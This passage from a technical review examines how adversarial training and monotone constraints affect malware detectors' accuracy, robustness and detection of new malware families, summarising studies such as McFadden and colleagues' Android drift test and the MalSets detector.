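| VOC12 photographs | 17.8 | 65.3 | 10.8 | 63.5 |
| Photographs from the internet | 30.3 | 70.9 | 76.5 | 73.1 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 28.2 | 77.9 | 8.9 | 9.4 |
| Uniform random noise | 12.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

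Song and colleagues attribute the losses to the classifier's internal features. After ordinary training, familiar images formed groups clearly separate from the others, but after adversarial training they overlapped considerably. The loss also depends on the detector. Using the same hardened classifier, ODIN missed 77.9% of digits while the Mahalanobis detector missed only 9.4%, so the classifier still held enough information to distinguish digits from its familiar classes.

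Hardening did help when an attacker altered the unfamiliar images to look familiar. The Mahalanobis detector missed 88.7% of the altered ImageNet photographs with the ordinary classifier and 47.9% with the hardened one. The classifier's training would not affect a separate outlier detector, but the two that Song and colleagues tested performed poorly on photographs. An autoencoder missed 53.5% of the unaltered ImageNet images, more than the Mahalanobis detector missed even after hardening.

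A detector might fail to recognize Quern as unfamiliar but still classify it as malware. The CIFAR-10 tests can't show whether a security classifier would raise an alarm, because none of the ten classes is malicious. The results matter most for systems that use a hardened classifier's features to choose unfamiliar files for analysts.

The type and strength of hardening made a large difference in later tests. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of hardened image models, found that models hardened against $\ell_\infty$ changes were worse than ordinary models at recognising outliers to CIFAR-10, while those hardened against $\ell_2$ changes were generally about as good.

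The broadest comparison, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), tested 21 outlier detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet by different methods. The next table shows results for some of the versions in its adversarial-training group, averaged over the detectors and eight sets of unfamiliar images. As in the previous table, the detectors accepted 95% of familiar images.

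| Changes allowed in training | Accuracy on familiar images (%) | Outliers missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_2$, up to 0.1 | 74.9 | 44.5 |
| $\ell_2$, up to 1 | 70.5 | 51.6 |
| $\ell_2$, up to 5 | 56.2 | 71.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, up to 8 of 255 brightness levels | 54.6 | 73.2 |

Ordinary accuracy fell along with outlier detection, so a general loss of model quality may explain part of the decline in detection. Krumpl and colleagues analyzed familiar images that the models classified correctly separately from those they misclassified. Outlier detection was worse for the less accurate models in both groups, so mistakes on familiar images do not explain the whole decline. But the study did not pair each hardened model with an equally accurate unhardened one, so we can't say how much of the decline is specific to hardening.

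Several studies suggest that developers can avoid much of this trade-off by changing the training objective. The RobustBench comparison included a model trained both to resist altered images and to give low-confidence predictions on unfamiliar ones, and it detected outliers better than ordinary models did. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) trained a detector on altered versions of both familiar images and outliers. The detector resisted attacks better than earlier methods and remained good at detecting unaltered outliers.

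*HALO* (2025) shows how this can happen with a simple geometric example. It places two known classes and two groups of outliers in separate squares on a plane, far enough apart that a model can classify the known classes and detect the outliers perfectly, even under attack. Adversarial training on the known classes alone does not produce such a model, because nothing in that training protects the outlier regions. The failure in this example comes from leaving outliers out of training, not from a conflict between resisting small perturbations and detecting outliers.

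In *Open-set Adversarial Defense*, Shao, Perera and colleagues (2020) ran a test that is closer to withholding an attack family. They trained networks on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and measured how well each recognised the other four as new. An ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.812 on unaltered images but 0.515 under attack, little better than chance. Their own network reached 0.791 under attack. As well as naming the class, it had to reconstruct the clean image and recognise how far the image had been rotated, which encouraged it to keep information it didn't need to tell the six known classes apart.

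The outliers used to train a security system would have to include unfamiliar harmless software. Otherwise the detector might learn to treat novelty as a sign of malice and flag any new program. The outliers would also have to be varied enough to represent attacks that nobody has seen, which is much harder to ensure for software than for squares on a plane.

### Learning new tasks with hardened features

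If hardening simply destroyed useful information, hardened models should be poor starting points for new tasks. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found the opposite. They took ImageNet models trained with and without hardening and adapted them to 12 other image classification tasks. In one set of tests they left the model unchanged and trained only a new final layer on labelled images from the new task. The hardened models had the higher average accuracy on all 12 tasks, though the differences were tiny on some:

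| New task | Hardened model (%) | Ordinary model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5 | 81.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2 | 60.1 |
| Aircraft models | 44.2 | 38.5 |
| Food | 69.3 | 65.7 |
| Flowers | 92.1 | 91.8 |
| Textures | 70.4 | 70.3 |

When the team retrained the whole network for each task, the advantage shrank to 3 points on CIFAR-100 and disappeared on a few other tasks. Salman and colleagues suggest that hardening gives a model more useful features but lowers its general accuracy, which counteracts this benefit. Among equally hardened models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on the new tasks.

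These results concern learning from labelled examples, so they are stronger evidence against the claim that hardening slows learning than against the claim that it lowers detection before any examples are labelled. A hardened detector might miss the first Quern files and then learn quickly once analysts had labelled some of them. Most of the new image tasks also involve everyday objects, for which features learned from ImageNet are likely to be useful. Features learned from the malware in the training data may not be as useful for detecting Quern.

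Salman and colleagues also describe a case in which hardening would prevent learning. Suppose a single pixel determines an image's class, with the value 0 in one class and $\delta$ in the other. An ordinary model can separate the classes however small $\delta$ is. A model trained to ignore changes of size $\varepsilon$ may produce the same features for both classes if $\delta$ is less than $\varepsilon$, and a new final layer could not then tell them apart. The radius argument applies here too, but in this case even labelled examples may not help unless developers retrain the earlier layers.

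The best amount of hardening varied with the task. A radius of 3 worked best for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but most other tasks needed a radius about ten times smaller. CIFAR images are small, and enlarging them to ImageNet size turns each pixel into several, which makes the differences between classes larger relative to the radius. When the researchers reduced all the datasets to the same low resolution before enlarging them, the effect of hardening became much more similar across tasks. The researchers could choose the best radius because they had labelled examples from each task, but a defender has to choose one before Quern appears.

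## What does adversarial training do to the detection of later malware?

Research on photographs can't show how adversarial training affects a malware detector as new malware appears, but research on spam filters gives some reason to expect a benefit. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) cites work in which ordinary spam classifiers lost up to 17% of their F1 score over time, while classifiers trained to anticipate spammers' next moves lost at most 7%. But spam changes largely because senders want to get past filters, whereas later malware also includes families unrelated to the old ones. The largest test on Android malware found that adversarial training made detectors worse at first and slightly better, on average, over the following years.

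### Seven detectors over three years

McFadden and colleagues used 224,965 apps published on Google Play between 2021 and 2024, about 10% of them malicious. They trained one version of each detector on apps from 2021 and another on apps from 2022, then tested both on later months without updating them. They repeated everything with ten random seeds. The detectors trained on 2022 apps had only two later years of data, so the "three-year" scores combine longer and shorter tests.

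The seven detectors are two SVMs, a random forest and four neural networks. The basic SVM is a linear model that adds up weighted features, and SecSVM is a variant that limits the weight of any one feature to resist evasion. Among the neural networks, DeepDrebin is a plain one, RAMDA is designed for robustness, HCC is trained to place similar apps close together, and DRMD is trained with rewards for correct decisions.

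The researchers hardened the detectors over 15 rounds. In each round, an automated attacker searched for altered versions of the training malware that evaded the current detector. The researchers then added these versions to the training data as malware and retrained the detector. In the stronger training, the attacker learned a new strategy each round, and the researchers kept every successful version it found while learning. In the weaker training, the attacker used a fixed search that kept returning to a small set of changes. After the stronger training, the learning attacker evaded the detectors 9.9% of the time, and the fixed search did so 16.3% of the time. After the weaker training, the rates were 62.4% and 35.6%.

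The table shows how the stronger training affected F1 scores (out of 100) on unaltered apps. The later scores are areas under time, which average the monthly results.

| Detector | First month, ordinary | First month, hardened | Later years, ordinary | Later years, hardened | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 83.3 | 81.8 | 23.5 | 31.8 | +8.3 |
| SecSVM | 78.7 | 60.8 | 24.7 | 32.2 | +7.5 |
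| RAMDA | 80.9 | 79.6 | 23.9 | 28.5 | +4.6 |
| DeepDrebin | 79.4 | 80.1 | 24.7 | 29.0 | +4.3 |
| SVM | 81.7 | 73.7 | 25.8 | 25.0 | −0.8 |
| DRMD | 76.8 | 65.9 | 36.0 | 33.8 | −2.2 |
| HCC | 82.3 | 81.7 | 28.6 | 26.3 | −2.3 |
| **Mean** | **80.4** | **74.8** | **26.7** | **29.5** | **+2.8** |

Later F1 rose after hardening for the four detectors that had started lowest and fell for the three that had started highest, although the SVM's drop is small enough to be chance. An unhardened DRMD still had a higher later F1 than any hardened detector, so a defender who considered only that score would have chosen a detector without hardening.

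The loss in the first month was a poor predictor of the later effect. SecSVM lost 17.9 points in the first month but gained 7.5 over the later years, while HCC lost almost nothing at first and 2.3 points later. The weaker training had a smaller effect in both directions, with a mean of 77.3 in the first month and 27.8 over the later years.

All the later scores are low. Unhardened detectors trained on 2021 apps missed 63.8% of malware from 2022, 86.6% from 2023 and 95.0% from 2024, averaged over three feature sets. Some of these misses are doubtful cases, because the researchers counted an app as malicious if just two antivirus products flagged it. When they required four, the detectors missed 46.9% of malware from 2022 and 66.2% from 2023. Hardening recovered only a small part of the loss with age. Monthly retraining without hardening raised the mean later score much further, to 49.8.

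The unhardened detectors also became easier to evade as they aged. An attacker who could see only their verdicts got 70.0% of the malware they initially detected from the training year past them, and 95.4% of the malware they initially detected from three years later. This may be because the later malware an old detector still catches tends to score only just above the threshold.

### Better detection or more alarms?

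McFadden and colleagues report F1 scores rather than detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate. A detector that merely flagged more apps as malicious could therefore show the same early loss and later gain. The counts below are invented to match the study's mean F1 scores exactly. Each row assumes 1,000 malicious and 9,000 harmless apps.

| Period and detector | Malicious apps caught | False alarms | F1 |
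|---|---|---|---|
| First month, ordinary | 780 | 160 | 80.4 |
| First month, more suspicious | 820 | 372 | 74.8 |
| Later years, ordinary | 160 | 40 | 26.7 |
| Later years, more suspicious | 220 | 272 | 29.5 |

In the first month the ordinary detector already catches most malware, so a lower threshold mainly adds false alarms. In later years the ordinary detector misses most malware, so the extra detections outweigh the extra false alarms in the F1 score. If the more suspicious detector were adjusted to give 40 false alarms again, it might catch only the original 160 malicious apps, or fewer. A real improvement could also explain the later score, since catching 180 malicious apps with 40 false alarms would give the same F1 of 29.5.

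Hardening could plausibly make a detector more likely to label any software malicious, because each round adds malicious examples to the training data and so raises the proportion of malware. When Kan and colleagues retrained Drebin on data that was mostly malware, detections and false alarms both rose. To separate the effect of this higher proportion from that of hardening itself, a researcher could train an unhardened detector on data with an equally large share of ordinary malware, or compare the hardened and unhardened detectors at the same false-positive rate. McFadden and colleagues report neither comparison.

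### Later malware is not all new

Even a real gain on later malware would not show that hardening helps with new families. McFadden and colleagues suggest that the altered samples act as new variants, which help most detectors generalise as malware starts to drift. This would mainly help detectors recognise changed versions of known families, because all the altered samples come from malware already in the training data.

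The average could rise even if detection of new families fell. Suppose 700 of 1,000 later malicious apps are updated versions of known families like Tallow, and 300 belong to new families like Quern. Hardening raises the number detected from 140 to 175 in the first group but lowers it from 30 to 15 in the second. Total detections rise from 170 to 190, although detections from new families fall by half. The study doesn't break down its later scores by family, so it can't show whether anything like this happened.

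The benefit may not extend to all changes within known families either. Adversarial training imitates deliberate evasion, but malware also changes through bug fixes and new functions, which *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* lists as a separate kind of evolution. Adversarial training may help with these changes only where they affect a program's features in much the same way as evasion does.

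The later scores rose for four of the seven detectors. This counts against the claim that hardening greatly reduces detection of everything unlike the training data, which should have lowered the scores for most detectors. The average could still hide a smaller loss confined to new families.

### Evasion techniques outside the training set

To test the detectors against new evasion techniques, McFadden and colleagues hardened them on half of the program modifications and at first limited the attacker to the same half. They then gave the attacker the rest in five steps, each adding 10% of the full set.

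| Form of hardening | Attack success with the defender's half | Attack success with the full stock |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 8.7% | 91.3% |
| Weaker | 49.5% | 96.1% |

The stronger training remained better at every step, but its lead shrank from about 41 percentage points to 5. In the main experiment, the defender had trained on the full stock of modifications, and the same kind of attacker using that stock succeeded only 9.9% of the time. The high success rate therefore came from modifications missing from the defender's training, not from an attack that no hardening could resist.

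This is a loss of protection, but it isn't evidence that hardening created a weakness. In another test, a similar attacker evaded the unhardened detectors 99.9% of the time, so the hardened ones were probably still slightly better against the full stock. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that adversarial training biases a model towards the changes it trained on and can reduce its robustness to others.

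This test used malware from the two years after the training period, but only samples that every detector caught before alteration. It therefore measures resistance to new alterations, not detection of new families. A hardened detector could do well against every alteration in the test and still miss most unaltered malware from those two years.

The defender's half came from the same general pool as the attacker's additions, so a more fundamental change of technique could be even harder to resist. But this attacker had full access to the detectors, and a real attacker without it might need much longer to find the gaps.

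### What determines the cost in accuracy

The accuracy a detector loses depends on its design, its features and the altered samples used to train it. Bostani and colleagues studied these factors with a framework called Rubik, training more than 1,000 Android models over six months. They compared a deep neural network, a shallow decision tree and a linear model. Each type used either 10,000 features, most of them absent from any given app, or a compact set of 379.

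They also compared realistic altered samples, which correspond to working apps, with unrealistic ones made by changing the feature list directly. The next table shows F1 scores on unaltered apps for one attack of each kind. The number of features the attacks could change varied between rows, so the losses are not strictly comparable across models.

| Model and features | Ordinary training | Hardened, unrealistic samples | Hardened, realistic samples |
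|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, 10,000 | 88.9 | 89.7 | 89.1 |
| Decision tree, 10,000 | 81.4 | 79.4 | 82.1 |
| Linear model, 10,000 | 86.1 | 72.6 | 85.1 |
| Neural network, 379 | 82.8 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| Decision tree, 379 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 77.5 |
| Linear model, 379 | 71.3 | 51.8 | 70.9 |

The neural network kept almost all its accuracy in every case, while unrealistic samples badly damaged the linear model. Bostani and colleagues suggest that such samples distort the boundary between the classes by making a model fit feature combinations that no working app could have. A flexible model can adjust to them more easily than a linear one. Increasing the proportion of altered samples in training usually made the neural network more robust with little loss of accuracy, but the linear model lost more accuracy.

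A small loss of accuracy may only mean that the hardening achieved little. To compare models that start from different levels, Bostani and colleagues calculate how much of the possible improvement each one achieved. If $R_v$ is the percentage of altered malware that the ordinary model detects and $R_h$ the percentage that the hardened one detects, the relative gain is

$$R_{\text{rel}}=\frac{R_h-R_v}{100-R_v}\times 100$$

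A model whose detection rate rises from 40% to 70% has gained 30 of the 60 points it could have gained, a relative gain of 50%. A model that rises from 80% to 90% has gained only 10 points, but its relative gain is also 50% because only 20 points were available.

Adversarial training that gives more protection can also lower F1 more, as the linear model with 10,000 features shows. Training on realistic samples lowered its F1 by only one point, but raised its detection of altered malware by just 9.7 points against the attack used in training and 0.6 points against another. Training on unrealistic samples lowered F1 by 13.5 points and raised detection by 46.1 and 49.0 points against the same two attacks. McFadden and colleagues' SVM followed a similar pattern. The weaker training lowered its F1 in the first month by one point, but the learning attacker still succeeded 99.9% of the time. The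 stronger training lowered F1 by eight points and cut the attacker's success rate to 9.8%.

This trade-off is not inevitable. The stronger training reduced attack success against their random forest to 1.9%, and the model lost only 1.5 points in the first month. Neural networks do not always avoid the trade-off, since DRMD lost 10.9 points.

The choice of features also affects whether robustness carries over from one attack to another. With 10,000 features, hardening the neural network on one realistic attack raised detection by 63.6 points against that attack but by only 0.3 against a second. With 379 features, hardening on the second attack raised detection by more than 80 points against both. Bostani and colleagues think this is because altered samples can cover more of the weak points in a small feature space. A small feature set may discard information that would help identify a new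 family, but they did not test this.

Their results concern malware from the same period as the training data. They used stratified sampling, which gives the training and test sets the same proportion of malicious apps, and tried to minimise drift. The finding that neural networks keep their accuracy therefore does not show that they stay accurate on later malware. In McFadden and colleagues' test, HCC kept its accuracy in the first month but did worse in later years.

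### Can altered copies stand in for an emerging campaign?

If altered copies of known malware resembled future attacks closely enough, a defender could train on them before those attacks arrived. Antonino Rullo's *Phantomware* tests a related idea for campaigns that have just begun, when a defender has only a few samples. Rullo used 57 Windows malware families and MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. For each family in turn, he trained the detector on only five of that family's samples, along with the other 56 families, and tested it on the family's next ten samples to appear.

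The detector had five examples of each of these families, so they are not strictly new. Before any augmentation, it caught 510 of the 570 test samples, including all ten from each of 34 families. It missed at least one sample from each of the other 23.

For those 23 families, Rullo compared two ways of adding training examples. The first used 11 techniques to alter the five known samples until they evaded the detector. The second, called Phantomware, created artificial points in the network's internal representation of files. It started from the representations of harmless files and moved them in the direction that distinguished the target family's samples from harmless ones. These points did not correspond to real programs, so there was no need to check that they still worked.

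Phantomware raised total detections from 510 to 558. Altered copies did about as well for 18 of the 23 families and worse for the other five. Their usefulness was hard to predict. For example, the original detector caught one of the ten test samples from a family called Vflooder.

| Source of altered Vflooder copies | Number of copies added | Test samples caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 of 10 |
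| One technique | 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Another technique | 49 | 4 of 10 |
| Three less successful techniques combined | 55 | 4 of 10 |

The five useful copies were further from the original samples in the network's internal representation, while the 49 less useful ones were crowded into a small region. Rullo concludes that variety matters more than quantity. But a defender facing a new campaign would not yet have the later samples needed to tell which technique produced the useful variety.

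Both methods also caused many more false alarms. The original detector flagged under 1% of harmless files. With Phantomware the rate rose to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family, and with altered copies it exceeded 10% for three families. Rullo did not compare the methods at a fixed false-positive rate, so lowering the original detector's threshold might have caught many of the same samples.

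Another of his tests supports this concern. He moved the artificial points in a direction taken from an unrelated malware family instead of the emerging family. The emerging family's direction gave better detection in 14 of the 23 cases, but the unrelated direction did at least as well in the other nine. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from treating more of the space around harmless files as suspicious, rather than from learning what the emerging family was like.

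The detector trained with Phantomware also caught 1,886 of 1,961 altered malware files (96%), so its better detection of emerging campaigns did not reduce its robustness in this test. However, the attacker had designed those files to evade the original detector, not the retrained one, and a detector that flags more files as malicious would catch more altered files anyway.

Training on altered copies of older malware is least likely to help when a campaign changes what its malware does. Rullo gives the example of ransomware that stops encrypting files directly and instead injects its code into another running process. The goal is the same, but the program behaves differently, and disguising older samples may never produce anything similar. A new family such as Quern could differ even more from the altered copies.

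## What do detectors give up when added content can never lower suspicion?

Adversarial training offers no guarantee against alterations that the defender left out of training. An attacker cannot evade a monotone classifier just by adding features to a detected sample, because added features never lower its malice score. However, a monotone classifier usually misses some ordinary malware that an unconstrained one would detect, and the size of this loss depends heavily on which features the detector uses.

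### A score that harmless features can't lower

A hypothetical detector checks for four features, adds up the weights of those it finds, and raises an alarm at a total of 3 or more. Ordinary training gives negative weights to features common in harmless software. The monotone version sets those weights to zero.

| Feature | Ordinary weight | Monotone weight |
|---|---|---|
| Opens other programs' files | 3 | 3 |
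| Deletes backup copies | 2 | 2 |
| Standard menus | −1 | 0 |
| Help pages | −2 | 0 |

The two versions score four programs as follows:

| Program | Features | Ordinary score | Monotone score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallow | Opens files, deletes backups | 5 | 5 |
| Tallow with added content | The same, plus menus and help pages | 2 | 5 |
| Harmless backup program | Opens files, menus, help pages | 0 | 3 |
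| Quern | Opens files | 3 | 3 |

Tallow evades the ordinary detector by carrying menus and help pages that it never uses. The monotone detector still gives Tallow a score of 5, however much harmless content its author adds. But the monotone detector also flags the backup program, because menus and help pages can't lower a program's score. To avoid this false alarm, the defender has to raise the threshold above 3, and the monotone detector then misses Quern. The ordinary detector catches Quern, but only until Quern's developers add a help page.

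This is one way monotonicity could particularly harm detection of new families. A new family may have few features that the detector associates with malware, so the best evidence against it may be that it lacks the usual signs of harmless software. A monotone detector can't use that evidence. Different weights wouldn't help, because the backup program has every feature that Quern has. A more specific feature, such as opening the browser's password file, would separate them.

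Formally, let $x\le x'$ mean that no feature value in $x'$ is lower than the corresponding value in $x$. A classifier with score $s$ is monotone if

$$x\le x'\quad\Rightarrow\quad s(x)\le s(x')$$

If a monotone classifier flags a sample, it also flags everything an attacker could make by raising that sample's feature values. This guarantee holds however large the increases are, but it doesn't cover removing or rewriting content. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) note in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker could still rewrite the program or pack it, which means compressing or encrypting its contents to hide them. The guarantee also doesn't help detect malware that scores below the threshold without any modification, as a new family might.

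The conversion from programs to features has to be monotone too. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, give the example of a feature that records each character's share of all text in a file. Adding text made of other characters lowers that feature's value. A similar problem affected MalConv, a network that reads bytes. Fleshman and colleagues restricted it to non-negative weights and reported almost no evasions, but according to *Mal2GCN* (2021), later studies evaded the restricted version by appending content. *Mal2GCN* attributes this to the layer that turns bytes into numbers, which keeps the network from being monotone even with non-negative weights.

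### The 13-point loss of 2018

*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018) gave an early estimate of what detectors give up. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues started with 200,000 features of Windows programs and kept about 100,000 that attackers could not easily change in the direction that would lower suspicion. They kept library imports, for example, because malware can import an extra library without using it but may break if it drops one it needs. They discarded the network addresses a program contacts because attackers can move to another server.

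Evidence that a program was harmless could still lower its score if that evidence was hard to forge. For example, a program signed by a trusted company received a lower score, since attackers can remove a signature but can't easily obtain one for their malware.

Incer and colleagues compared a monotone model on the reduced features with an ordinary model on all features, both built from decision trees. On average over five test periods, the ordinary model detected 74.6% of malware with 0.9% false positives, and the monotone model detected 61.9% with 1.0%. They called the loss of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. The two models differed in their features as well as in the constraint, so the comparison can't show how much of the loss came from monotonicity.

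They also tested older models on later periods without retraining them. The ordinary model caught more malware than the monotonic one in all ten tests and raised fewer false alarms in six. Its lead in detection averaged 8 points, compared with 13 immediately after training. False-positive rates ranged from 0.4% to almost 11%, so these averages are only rough, but they show no sign that monotonicity reduced detection more as malware changed.

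Using both models together recovered most of the loss. One combination, which raised an alarm if either model did, detected 73% of the malware with 1.1% false positives. The monotone model caught 56% of the malware in that test, and attackers could not have hidden this portion by adding content. Only the ordinary model caught another 17%, which attackers might have been able to disguise.

Microsoft added monotone models to its antivirus service in late 2018 and ran them alongside ordinary ones. The company reported in 2019 that the monotone models detected less malware overall, but that each month one of them blocked malware on about 200,000 devices where nothing else had stopped it. Its main example was LockerGoga, ransomware that appeared in early 2019 with a trusted digital signature. The monotone models ignored signatures, so the signature could not lower LockerGoga's score. Monotonicity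 may therefore help detect a new family with features that look benign, even if it makes it harder to detect one like Quern that merely lacks suspicious features. Microsoft gave no detection rates for either kind.

### The cost with different features

With a few well-chosen features, a monotone detector can perform almost as well as an ordinary one. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* on websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Their detectors used seven features, such as the number of background tasks a page runs, and higher values were always more suspicious. An ordinary tree model caught 100% of the malicious sites and a monotone one caught 99.8%, both with a false positive rate of 0.3%.

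For spam accounts on Twitter, the team constrained six of 15 features. More followers could still lower an account's score, because followers cost money. The constraints reduced detection from 87.0% to 86.7% and raised false positives from 2.3% to 2.7%. A linear model with non-negative weights caught only 70.1%, so the type of model also matters. All these tests used random splits, with no families withheld.

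Gimenez and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such variation. They prove that any detector robust to a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotone classifier working on suitably transformed features. With the right features, a monotone detector therefore need not give up more than a robust one does. But the proof constructs the transformation from an existing robust detector, so it doesn't give developers a way to find one.

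Their system, ERDALT, tries to learn the transformation from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker replaces a call to one Windows function with a call to an equivalent one. The count for the original function falls by one and the count for its replacement rises by one, so the first count is unsafe on its own, but the sum of the two stays the same. ERDALT looks for combinations like this. If a transformation $T$ turns program $z$ into $T(z)$, the change in its features is

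$$\delta=\varphi(T(z))-\varphi(z)$$

ERDALT multiplies the features by a matrix $A$ and passes the result to a monotone network. Training pushes $A$ towards values for which $A\delta$ has no negative entries for any known attack, where $\delta$ is the change the attack makes to the features. The effects of successive transformations add up, so combining them still can't lower the monotone network's inputs. This protects against replacements as well as additions, but the guarantee holds only if training covers every feature change attackers can produce. Gimenez and colleagues had 1,033 altered files to learn from, so they describe ERDALT as only empirically robust.

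Their experiments show how much the performance loss from the constraint depends on the features. The table gives AUROC with and without monotonicity on the same features. EMBER is an older version of the feature set used in EMBER2024.

| Features | Model | Ordinary | Monotone | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chosen by hand | Neural network | 0.899 | 0.690 | 0.209 |
| 40 chosen by hand | Decision trees | 0.923 | 0.762 | 0.161 |
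| EMBER features that known attacks never lowered | Decision trees | 0.938 | 0.867 | 0.071 |
| All EMBER features | Decision trees | 0.975 | 0.927 | 0.048 |
| All EMBER features | Neural network | 0.916 | 0.874 | 0.042 |
| EMBER features combined by ERDALT | Neural network | 0.943 | 0.930 | 0.013 |

The hand-picked features include counts of file sections and imported functions, which are hard for an attacker to reduce. But large harmless programs probably have high counts too, so a rule that higher values can only add suspicion suits these features poorly. On the mining websites, by contrast, higher values were more suspicious.

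The researchers measured robustness as the share of 200 detected files that withstood eight automated attacks, each limited to a minute. The ordinary network on EMBER features reached 82.0%, and the monotone one only 71.5%, because attackers can lower many of those features. ERDALT's feature combinations alone raised robustness to 91.0%, and the full method reached 96.0%. Tree models with adversarial training still lost less accuracy, keeping an AUROC of up to 0.976 while about 95% of attacks failed.

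These figures are also evidence about new families, although Gimenez and colleagues don't present them that way. They trained on 120 malware families and tested on 550 others. ERDALT's AUROC was 0.930, slightly higher than the ordinary network's 0.916. In this case, hardening did not reduce overall performance on new families, whereas monotonicity without the feature combinations did. But AUROC doesn't show how much of this malware each detector would catch at a low false-positive rate. The study also had no matching test on known families, so we can't tell whether the losses in the table were larger for new ones.

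### How MalSets handles features it has never seen

Detectors also lose information by using a fixed feature list. The features in the Android detector Drebin are text strings, such as permissions, web addresses and the names of an app's components. Most detectors use 10,000 strings chosen from the training data and record which ones each app contains. If an app from a new family contains a suspicious web address that isn't on the list, the address can't raise the app's score.

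Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, measured how common this is in the Google Play collection that the REPLICANT study also used. Of the distinct strings in the test period, 85% never occurred in the training year, but this figure gives a string found in one app the same weight as one found in thousands. The usual 10,000-string list covered 28% of a typical app's strings in the training year and 27% in the test period, so most of what the list leaves out was already missing in the training year.

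Their detector, MalSets, reads every string. A general-purpose text encoder, a model that gives similar texts similar lists of numbers, converts each string $s$ into a list $e(s)$. A small neural network $\phi$ turns this list into 200 values, none of them negative. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps only the largest value found among all the app's strings $S$, a step called max pooling:

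$$r_j(S)=\max_{s\in S}\phi_j(e(s))$$

The final layer, or head, adds up the pooled values with weights $w_j$ that can't be negative:

$$f(S)=b+\sum_j w_j\,r_j(S),\qquad w_j\ge 0$$

Suppose there are two positions instead of 200, and Tallow's two strings have the values (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7). The pooled result is (0.9, 0.7). Adding a harmless string with values (0.3, 0.4) doesn't change the result, and adding one with (0.1, 0.8) would raise the second number to 0.8. No added string can lower either number, so none can lower the score. Only the head needs a constraint, so the small network can still learn complicated patterns within each string.

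The guarantee holds only if the attacker leaves the original strings in place. Renaming a component removes one string and adds another, so the guarantee does not cover it. It also does not cover other removals or most ways of disguising code. Herzog and colleagues did not test such attacks.

### MalSets over 30 months

The researchers trained MalSets and the detectors they compared it with on apps from 2021, then updated them every month with labels for 400 new apps. They used the first half of 2022 to choose settings and averaged the results over the following 30 months. The attackers could insert up to 100 pieces of code taken from harmless apps, and ranged from one that chose the code at random to one with full access to the detector.

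No attack got a detected app past MalSets. The strongest attacker got 96.5% of initially detected malware past the same design with an ordinary head. Without attacks, however, the version with the ordinary head had the highest F1 score in the comparison, 48.1 out of 100. MalSets scored 38.4, slightly above the 37.5 of DeepDrebin, a plain neural network, and far above the 23.9 of the best earlier monotone detector.

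The monotone head helped less under attack when the detectors could learn from altered apps. In another test, where the strongest attacker altered all the malware and the altered apps entered the monthly updates, MalSets stayed at 38.4, while the version with the ordinary head fell to 36.7. That version fell to 30.3 when the attacker also made the apps look harmless enough to avoid selection for labelling. Compared with the ordinary head, the monotone head scored 9.7 points lower without attacks and 1.7 or 8.1 points higher with them. A defender who expects attackers to disguise only some of their malware in this way might do better with the ordinary head and regular retraining.

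### Robustness or representation?

Herzog and colleagues also compared ordinary and monotone versions of simpler detectors. The table shows F1 scores without attacks.

| Detector and features | Ordinary | Monotone | Share of F1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network, 10,000 strings | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| Decision trees, 10,000 strings | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Linear model, 10,000 strings | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
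| Max pooling, 10,000 strings | 45.7 | 36.9 | 19% |
| Max pooling and text encoder, 10,000 strings | 42.9 | 35.0 | 18% |
| Max pooling and text encoder, all strings (MalSets) | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

The constraint itself lowers accuracy, since every detector did worse with it when its features stayed the same. How much accuracy a detector loses depends partly on how it combines its features. The plain neural network lost almost two-thirds of its F1 score because all its weights had to be non-negative. Constraining only its output layer still reduced F1 to 17.5, and the strongest attack still succeeded every time.

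Reading new strings did not reduce the F1 lost to robustness. With the text encoder, using all strings instead of 10,000 raised F1 by 5.2 points with the ordinary head but by only 3.4 with the monotone one. A longer fixed list of strings helped the monotone max-pooling detectors about as much. With 100,000 strings from the training year, F1 was 38.6 with the text encoder and 40.5 without it, so MalSets gained no F1 from strings that first appeared later. Its confidence scores better indicated which of its verdicts were wrong, which could help when choosing apps for analysts to label.

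More detailed features reduce one source of loss. If a harmless app has every feature of a malicious one, as the backup program did with Quern, a monotone detector can't flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app. Herzog and colleagues found that this problem affected 32% of malware when they used 10,000 strings as features, 14% with 100,000 and 3% with all strings. But F1 did not improve when they went from 100,000 strings to all of them, so other causes must explain most of the remaining loss. One may be that many harmless apps share most, though not all, of the features found in malware.

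Better features can therefore make the performance loss from monotonicity much smaller, and on some problems nearly zero, but they have not eliminated it for Android malware. The comparisons use F1, so they don't show how much of the loss comes from missed malware and how much from extra false alarms.

Neither Herzog and colleagues nor Incer and colleagues break down their results by family. In the MalSets tests, the detectors also received new labels every month. The 9.7 points MalSets lost could have come mainly from new families with few familiar signs of malice, or from known malware that resembles ordinary apps.

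## Do hardened detectors learn new attacks more slowly, and does learning weaken them?

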